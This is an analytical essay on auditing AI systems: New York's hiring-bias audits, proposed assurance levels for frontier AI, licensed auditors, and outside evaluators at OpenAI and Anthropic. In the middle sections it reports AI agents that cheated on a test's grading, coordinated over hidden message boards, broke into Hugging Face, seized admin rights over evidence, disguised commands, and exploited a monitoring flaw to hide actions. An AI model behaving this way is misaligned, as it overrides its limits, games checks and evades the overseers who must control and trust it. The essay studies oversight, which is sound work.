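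New York has no equivalent of an election auditor's manifest, so outsiders can't tell from the published audits how many others should exist. The city could fix much of this by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no software that requires one. A former employee or vendor could then expose a false statement. Without such a requirement, outsiders can check the arithmetic in the audits they find but learn very little about the employers that published nothing.

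### The state reviews the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), job applicants often don't know that AI is screening them. Applicants who don't know this are unlikely to complain.

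Even when people do complain, their complaints may not reach the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's information line with test complaints, and most never got to the department. One caller was told to take her complaint to the employer it was about. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that offers help with these audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for their business.

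The department had also reviewed 32 companies whose audits researchers had already located, and it found very little wrong. The Comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the data, the independence of the auditors and how employers had posted the results. The two public bodies reached very different conclusions about the same published documents, so even a simple audit has to be read by someone competent to judge it.

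The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train its staff, track complaints and use more technical expertise, but it refused to set up a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to look for violators without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department does have this power and rarely uses it.

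The law is still in force, and the department has since grown. In September 2026 it announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help it build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). These specialists could do the checks that the Comptroller found lacking. The department has also proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability by blaming their technology. Its best-known case so far under the new commissioner is a $131.5 million settlement over delivery workers' pay, which did not involve bias audits.

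### Four levels of audit for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues take almost the opposite approach to New York's. They want audits of the most advanced AI companies to cover the whole company, use whatever methods the auditors think best, and rely mostly on confidential evidence. Their four grades of assurance, called AI Assurance Levels or AALs, tell outsiders how much a given audit is worth:

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | What they may still miss |
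|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of compute use, safety documents, staff from several teams | Problems in anything they didn't sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
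| AAL-3, high | Years | Everything inside all the models, and any process or decision they ask about | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or chips, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records from all the computers, surprise inspections, and sample chips to take apart | Entirely new ways of cheating, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

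Outsiders can be more confident in an audit's conclusions at each higher level. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor can say that there were no glaring problems, but she has relied largely on what the company told her. At AAL-2 she relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself, for example by repeating some of the company's tests. An AAL-3 conclusion is very likely to be true. An AAL-4 conclusion should hold even if a well-funded company is trying hard to cheat, so Brundage and colleagues have this level in mind for treaties between rival governments.

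They estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. For now they recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 if investment began soon.

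Audits at the two levels recommended today can't establish whether a company stayed under a limit on training compute. An AAL-2 auditor could look at records of how the company allocated its computers, but only an auditor at AAL-3 or above could say that there had been no undisclosed run above the limit.

The proposal handles missing evidence better than New York's law does. Job applicants can't conclude anything when a New York employer has posted no audit on its website. Under the proposal, an auditor who is refused access without a good reason should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do, and the refusal would count against the AI company in the audit report. This works only once a company has agreed to an audit or a law has required one.

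Auditing the whole company, including models only its staff use, also makes it harder for the company to avoid scrutiny by defining a system narrowly. The company can still change a filter or give a model new tools soon after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when such changes undermine them, while New York accepts a bias audit for a year.

The levels are simple to state, but an outsider has to know what they mean. "Passed an AAL-1 audit" may sound reassuring to someone who doesn't know that AAL-1 can't detect deliberate concealment. Some other industries wouldn't call such a review an audit. Publishing a plain explanation of what each audit could have missed next to its result would help more than the level number alone.

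### When more access helps

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, examined when it is worth pushing for access to the internals of a company's models. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor, and varied how far into a model each probe had access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, much as a bias audit does. The researchers created 1,650 small models with different amounts of bias and used probes that made 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More queries and a larger probe improved the estimates more than seeing inside the model did.

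In another task, the developer might be cheating by passing on the model's response to a different question from the one the auditor submitted. For example, a company could receive a test application from a woman and return the score for an otherwise identical man. Access to the model's inner workings was decisive here, because the final answer alone can look normal.

The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to one layer of the models' inner workings was crucial, but more data and larger probes helped only modestly. For kinds of lies that were not in a probe's training data, more access sometimes didn't help.

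The models in the first two tasks were far simpler than a commercial AI system, and a cleverer auditor might do better than these probes with the same resources. But the results suggest that a regulator should decide what an audit is for before deciding what access to demand. A large amount of good data may be enough for an employer who honestly wants to know whether its software is biased. If the auditor suspects that the company is manipulating the data, she needs to see more than the software's answers. Goyal and colleagues also suggest that a company unwilling to open its model to auditors could sometimes offer them more queries or computing power instead, though their second task shows that this may not work when the auditor trusts the company least.

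### Who picks and pays the auditor

New York's rules disqualify an auditor who has helped to develop or use the software, who works for the employer or vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. But the employer may still choose the auditor and pay the fee. The AALs relax or tighten this depending on how much confidence the audit is supposed to give:

| Arrangement | Who picks and pays | What the public sees | Whether a second auditor could repeat the work |
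|---|---|---|---|
| New York's bias audits | The employer | Counts and ratios | The division, yes. The rest would require the applicants' records |
| AAL-1 and AAL-2 | The company may pay, with rules on conflicts of interest that are stricter at AAL-2 | A summary with the scope, conclusions and level | Only with similar access to the company |
| AAL-3 | Somebody other than the company pays | A summary | An oversight body gets the full report and can inspect the audit |
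| AAL-4 | Several independently selected teams do the work, and governments are probably involved | A summary | Yes, because the teams check the company separately |

At the two levels that are realistic now, the auditor may therefore depend on the company for her fee. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms that would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between AI companies and audit firms. AAL-2 auditors would also have to earn their income from a range of clients. These measures would reduce the pressure on auditors but not remove it.

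The rules that already bind frontier AI companies demand much less. Goyal and colleagues give an example of a serious event that a narrow definition exempted from reporting. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines these in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI had no duty under this law to report the break-in because, as in New York, the definition settled the question before anyone looked at the evidence.

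Companies that signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 promised to work with an outside auditor. A company could keep that promise by commissioning a three-week review of one product or by opening all its systems for years. Unless it discloses the scope and length of the audit, outsiders can't tell how much scrutiny it will face.

Congress may also limit what the states can require. A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act became public in June 2026. For three years, it would stop states from passing or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). New York's hiring law would probably survive, because it regulates how employers use software. A state law requiring audits of how companies train their models would be more vulnerable.

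### Licensed private auditors

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, wants governments to license private auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have put forward a similar idea. The government would set safety standards in terms of results, and the licensed organisations would check whether developers meet them. Developers would join voluntarily and choose which organisation to use. Those that were certified would get some protection from lawsuits. An organisation that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence.

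Under this arrangement, elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would work out how to measure it. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that this division could protect factual findings from political pressure. Competition should push auditors to find better tests, and protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to take part.

The policy analyst Keller Scholl thinks the incentives would ruin independent AI audits. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that something very similar happened with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an analyst didn't think a bundle deserved the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. The agencies had government approval, but a strict one would have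 lost business immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings were years away and never large enough to threaten its survival.

Scholl expects AI auditors to do the minimum that their licence requires and to compete on speed and price. Customers may not push them to do more. A building's buyer wants it to be safe from fire because a fire would damage her own property. A company buying an AI product may prefer one with a lenient auditor if that means more features, since other people would bear much of the harm from an accident.

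He finds little reassurance in financial auditing. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of only $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after Enron, an energy company it audited, collapsed, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. A regulator of AI auditors could face the same problem if only a handful of organisations can do the work, since taking away one licence might leave several developers without an auditor.

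One possible answer is to punish bad results sooner. Hadfield and Clark's version would let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties on developers, a power that Scholl says is missing from Fathom's version. This would give an honest auditor more power, but she would still be penalising her own customers. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, that could inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation. The credit rating agencies show that official approval is not enough, so this body would have to inspect audits before a disaster happens.

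Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests, because an auditor would get the same amount of work however good she was. This seems too pessimistic, since a regulator could give auditors with better records more of the assignments, so that they competed to impress the regulator and not the developers. But their records would be hard to judge, because a lax auditor and a strict one will look the same until something goes wrong. The regulator could have a second auditor repeat a random sample of audits, but developers would have to give the second auditor the same access as the first.

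New York's experience suggests another weakness that random assignment wouldn't fix, which is that companies can withhold audit results. The prescribed formula and the lack of a pass mark gave employers less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but some still kept their results private. A licensing system would need to stop developers from doing this, for example by having the auditor send every result directly to the regulator, including those from audits the developer abandoned.

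## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

At the end of July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices to study how its AI agents came to break into Hugging Face. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little or no supervision.) OpenAI and the researchers negotiated the terms of the visit themselves. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outsiders much more access, but they still negotiate the details separately with each evaluator.

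### Six days with the transcripts

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced the break-in to a test called ExploitGym. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, was under contract to METR.

Each agent in the test had to break into a program through one specified weakness. The test designers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the automatic marking worked.

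OpenAI chose the period the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had added one of them, which was whether the design of the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. All other questions were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether the company had investigated the incident properly. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

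The researchers were due to spend two days on site. They had about 285 transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote out along the way. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them a broader set, for a total of about 1,300. With the extra time, the researchers corrected at least one misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some project, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the cheating.

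To check whether the broader set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity. If a tenth of the messages had come from missing agents, they would have expected to find about ten they couldn't trace. The check is easy to follow, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so it could not reveal anything missing from both.

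The researchers also had to take several things on trust. They could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted it. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI told them the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw nothing to suggest otherwise.

The agents under investigation had also had access to the evidence. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but can't rule it out. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had disguised one command as another. All the cases the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a successful forgery might leave no trace in a transcript.

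Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. These copies wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The copy that summarised this did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second copy reviewed the summary and suggested that the summary might be too harsh, because other agents had approved the attack.

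Wijk and colleagues say they might not have noticed if Sol, the OpenAI model they used in their investigation, had lied to them. An outsider who relies on their report is therefore also relying on Sol, whose work three specialists could only spot-check. They also say, plausibly, that they could not have done the investigation in the time available without Sol.

### What OpenAI could remove from the report

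OpenAI could cut any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the published report, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They also marked where OpenAI had removed details of how the main model was trained and used.

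The researchers state on the first page that, apart from the gaps noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them describe the cut, they could not have made this statement, and readers would have known from its absence that something was missing, though not what.

The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their conclusions, but they admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers still can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

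OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. The report mentions that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis, but METR did not check that analysis. METR's researchers had not seen the report, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

METR had already given companies a say in what it published. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the company then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

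From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also each had one researcher inside OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had to use OpenAI's devices and were accompanied on site. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified this.

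OpenAI received a 61-page report of that exercise, and the public got a broad summary in October. Although the evaluators saw more of OpenAI's internal systems than the Hugging Face team had, the public learned less about what they found. This time the evaluators had no right to disclose OpenAI's redactions independently, so the public could not tell whether anything important was missing.

### The September pledges and the October negotiations

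In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They would assess whether its models behave as intended and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. On 12 September, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

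Both companies also made promises about publication. Reuters quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI as promising them "editorial independence". OpenAI published more detailed principles on 22 September, under which evaluators would control their findings but companies could protect sensitive information. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would also have time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible when the finding is a security hole that somebody could exploit.

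Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic had not yet decided what Faculty would be allowed to see or how it would report.

More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for outside evaluation. It called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

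The negotiations that followed were about these same things. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. One person said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. If the second rule applied to evaluation organisations and not just to individuals, it would make each organisation more dependent on a single company.

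Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. Anthropic could block a report by Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, if Faculty counts as new. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The evaluators did not have that right of disclosure when the summary of the monitoring exercise came out two weeks later.

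### Three dismissals

During these talks, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three researchers said Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything,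 according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said it had also found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not say what the breach was. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns and repeated its commitment to embedded evaluators. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that the company also told staff it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping the promise to embed auditors.

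Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because a company may have good legal reasons not to publish the evidence against former employees, and employees can sincerely misunderstand why they lost their jobs. But the dispute affects the audits whoever is right. Evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look, and employees who have to guess what they may share will probably say less. The letter asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

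### Four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, a newsletter by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes many of the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will study | Length | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
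| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No fixed term reported | Saved copies of the model, and records of its training, tests and monitoring | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
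| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | No fixed term reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. METR may decide what to look for within the training run, but OpenAI picked the run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. A second METR project, on monitoring, still depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

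Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward OpenAI's models for subverting the company's control, that demanding tests don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Four months of searching selected records can't prove the third claim, though one clear example of an attempt would disprove it. The most Apollo could report in support of that claim is that it found no attempts in the records it searched.

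Under its terms, Transluce could find that OpenAI tests a dangerous internal model badly and be unable to tell the public.

Goodfire's work looks least like an audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI, since it mainly helps the company's researchers find and fix problems. He also cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but readers of its findings should know about its commercial tie to a client that has tried to buy it and might try again. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

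### When OpenAI declines to confirm something

Apollo's terms are the most detailed about what readers will and won't see. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. If anything is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

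But a passage can be both confidential and unfavourable. Suppose Apollo finds that a model learned to hide its mistakes because of a particular reward used in training. The formula for that reward is a trade secret, so OpenAI could have it removed without breaking the rule. Readers would see Apollo's conclusion and a note that the evidence was missing. They could learn almost nothing from the gap about whether OpenAI was hiding something, because removing a harmless formula would leave the same gap. They would have to rely on Apollo's note, written by people who had seen the formula.

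OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) This is worse for readers than a redaction, since Apollo can't say how much the withheld information matters if it has never seen it. It can only list the questions it couldn't assess, which it has promised to do.

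What employees say is subject to a stricter rule. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two days during training. There are three possible outcomes:

1. OpenAI formally confirms the statement, and Apollo can publish it.
2. Apollo finds the two-day gap in the monitoring records, and can publish it without OpenAI's confirmation.
3. OpenAI declines to confirm it and Apollo can't establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined, and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

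The rule is useful because employees can be wrong, and a reader has more reason to believe a statement that the company has formally confirmed or that Apollo has checked against records. But in the third case, the reader has to interpret a refusal without knowing what OpenAI refused to confirm.

Suppose she first put the chance of a serious gap in the monitoring at 20 per cent. She guesses that OpenAI would refuse to confirm a statement about a serious gap 60 per cent of the time. If there was no serious gap, the statement was mistaken or about something harmless, but OpenAI might still refuse 30 per cent of the time, to protect a trade secret or because its lawyers were cautious. In 100 such cases, 20 would involve a serious gap, and 12 of those would end in a refusal. The other 80 would produce 24 refusals. Of the 36 refusals, 12 would therefore involve a serious gap, so a refusal should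 raise her estimate from 20 per cent to 33 per cent.

If OpenAI refused only 5 per cent of harmless statements, those statements would account for 4 refusals, and the reader's estimate should rise to 12 in 16, or 75 per cent. How much she can learn from a refusal therefore depends on how often the company refuses for innocent reasons, which she can't tell from one report.

Apollo could help by publishing how many confirmations it asked for and how many OpenAI refused. One refusal out of 40 would stand out, while 20 would suggest that refusals were routine and that no single one meant much. With 20 refusals, though, Apollo would also have lost half of what staff told it.

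A report that mentions no refusals would not be very reassuring either. The terms, as quoted, allow Apollo to mention a refusal but do not require it to. Apollo may also have heard nothing worth confirming, because OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with something awkward to say may therefore prefer not to approach them, particularly so soon after the dismissals.

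### How far this is from an employee's access

METR had said in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The November agreements give them less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. Both kinds of access matter because evaluators can't ask for records of a problem they don't know exists. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

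Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He still welcomes the agreements because the work is useful, the organisations are credible, and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and they have a process for requesting the company's statements about things they learn informally. In the announcement, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says they support its commitments under the White House accord.

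Some of the restrictions are easy to defend. Slack messages contain personal matters and details of unreleased products, and giving six evaluators full access to a company's systems adds six people through whom a spy could steal the models. Starting with a narrow project and expanding it is also a normal way to test an arrangement, and the second Transluce assessment is supposed to bring broader access, including information on how test results influence decisions to release a model. But these reasons were just as good in September, when Altman made the pledge, and OpenAI could have said then that it would start with something much smaller.

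### Why nobody can repeat the work

To check METR's account of the Hugging Face incident, an outsider would need the transcripts, which OpenAI holds, and the main model, which OpenAI has switched off. They also couldn't recreate METR's in-depth interviews with nine researchers. A cryptographic proof could confirm that a model got a certain score on a test, but not that someone read 1,300 transcripts with good judgement.

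The best independent evidence comes from Hugging Face, the victim. It says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts are consistent with that date. Hugging Face's records could confirm other facts about what the agents did on its systems, but not the agents' reasoning or what they were doing to OpenAI at the same time.

OpenAI could make a later review possible without publishing anything secret. If it posted a hash of the transcripts now, a future team or a court could confirm that it had received the same files as METR. OpenAI could also give the same question to two evaluators, who would work separately and compare results only at the end. Under the November agreements, the evaluators mostly have separate subjects, so using four widens coverage but gives readers little chance to see whether two teams with the same evidence would agree.

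A second team with the same instructions would also have the same limits. METR's team was instructed not to consider whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a pattern of similar incidents. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its four evaluators. The state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. OpenAI may be able to answer this allegation, but readers can't use METR's report to decide who is right.

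## Experiments on whether people trust procedures they understand

If outsiders can't repeat an investigation like METR's, a clearer explanation of it might still persuade them, whether or not it should. Researchers have studied the effect of explanations by giving randomly chosen groups different accounts of the same procedure, mostly in education, lending, public services and elections. Most experiments measured how much people said they trusted the procedure, and only a few measured whether people could tell a good result from a bad one.

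### One grade, three explanations

Students in a large online course marked one another's essays, and software adjusted the marks because some students mark harshly or carelessly. In Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016), 103 of these students received one of three explanations of their grade. Students in the first group saw the grade and were told that it came from their peers. Those in the second group were also told that a statistical procedure had corrected it for their peers' bias and accuracy. The third group got the same explanation as the second, plus each peer's marks and the adjustments.

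The students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to be fair. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted students as disappointed if they gave themselves a grade more than two points higher than the one they received.

| What students saw | Trust among disappointed students | Trust among the others |
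|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and an explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the explanation and the peers' marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

In the first and third groups, disappointed students trusted the system about one standard deviation less than the other students did, a large gap. The second group had no such gap. Across all students, explanation had no significant effect on trust.

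Few students could have learned much from the explanation, which mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". Only the third group had evidence to check, and its disappointed members trusted the system least. The extra figures may have confused them, since the third group rated its understanding lower than the second did. Kizilcec also suggests that the figures drew students' attention back to the disappointing grade. If so, an audited company's rivals or critics might become more suspicious after seeing the underlying data, even if the data are sound. But each group had only 30 to 39 students, only some of whom were disappointed, so the experiment needs repeating with many more people.

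### Access to the algorithm and reasons for the decision

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) distinguishes access to an algorithm from an explanation of its decision, two kinds of openness that people often confuse. Participants read about a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation increased trust more than access did, and some of the increase extended to the human official, but the effects differed between the two scenarios.

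Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the work in a different cultural setting. They found that explanation again increased trust, but that access also mattered. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

These experiments probably underestimate the value of access. Participants who read that an algorithm is open to inspection gain nothing from it during the survey, because the benefit takes time and depends on other people doing the inspecting. Swiss voters, for example, gained a great deal from the published voting code because specialists found the flaw in it.

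Explanations seem to have modest effects on the wider public. In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) asked nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about six systems used in areas such as health, finance and employment. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people slightly more willing to let the systems decide. The explanation worked mainly by making people feel more favourable towards the systems, and less by changing their beliefs about them, and their worries about privacy remained.

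A study of police software raises the possibility that the content of an explanation hardly matters. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, the second with 1,005 people, and concluded that explanations of any kind increased trust, including trusting behaviour. They suggest that people may simply respond to seeing the government make an effort. If so, an AI company might also gain trust by making an effort to explain a worthless audit.

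### More confidence and worse judgement

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reports an experiment with 8,860 British adults on whether explanations help people catch an algorithm's mistakes. Each participant judged five decisions by a simple lending algorithm and earned money for right answers. Two of the decisions were correct, and the other three wrongly refused credit because the algorithm had used false data, relied too heavily on one fact, or ignored something important.

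One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, where the data came from, and how the applicant compared with earlier applicants. A second group saw which facts the algorithm had used and how much each one counted. A third saw a combination of the two, and a fourth saw that combination plus the exact rule behind the decision.

| Share of participants who | Data | Factors | Combination | Combination and rule |
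|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, averaged over all five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Caught the false data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Caught the reliance on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Caught the missing fact | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

In the case of the missing fact, the algorithm refused an applicant who earned £280,000 because it did not take income into account. People who had the rule could see that the algorithm had followed it, and only 31 per cent objected. Belton and colleagues suggest that the rule led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it instead of asking whether it made sense. Or people may find errors harder to spot when they have more to read. Only 34 per cent of the fourth group also correctly answered a basic question about what the algorithm was for,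 compared with 46 per cent of the first.

Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any explanation was better than none. The list of all the data may have reminded the first group about income. For the last two kinds of error, the researchers based the "right" answer on their own prediction of who would miss a payment, which participants couldn't check. But the sample was large, and the drop from 51 to 31 per cent is hard to dismiss.

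A compute audit could mislead its readers in the same way. Someone who confirms that six times the parameters times the tokens is less than 10^25 may feel she has checked the company's claim and not think to ask about a second training run.

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020) found that even experienced people missed some of an algorithm's mistakes. A regulator with trained staff would probably do better than the public, but it should test its staff on faulty audits before relying on their judgment.

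### What reassures voters about an audit

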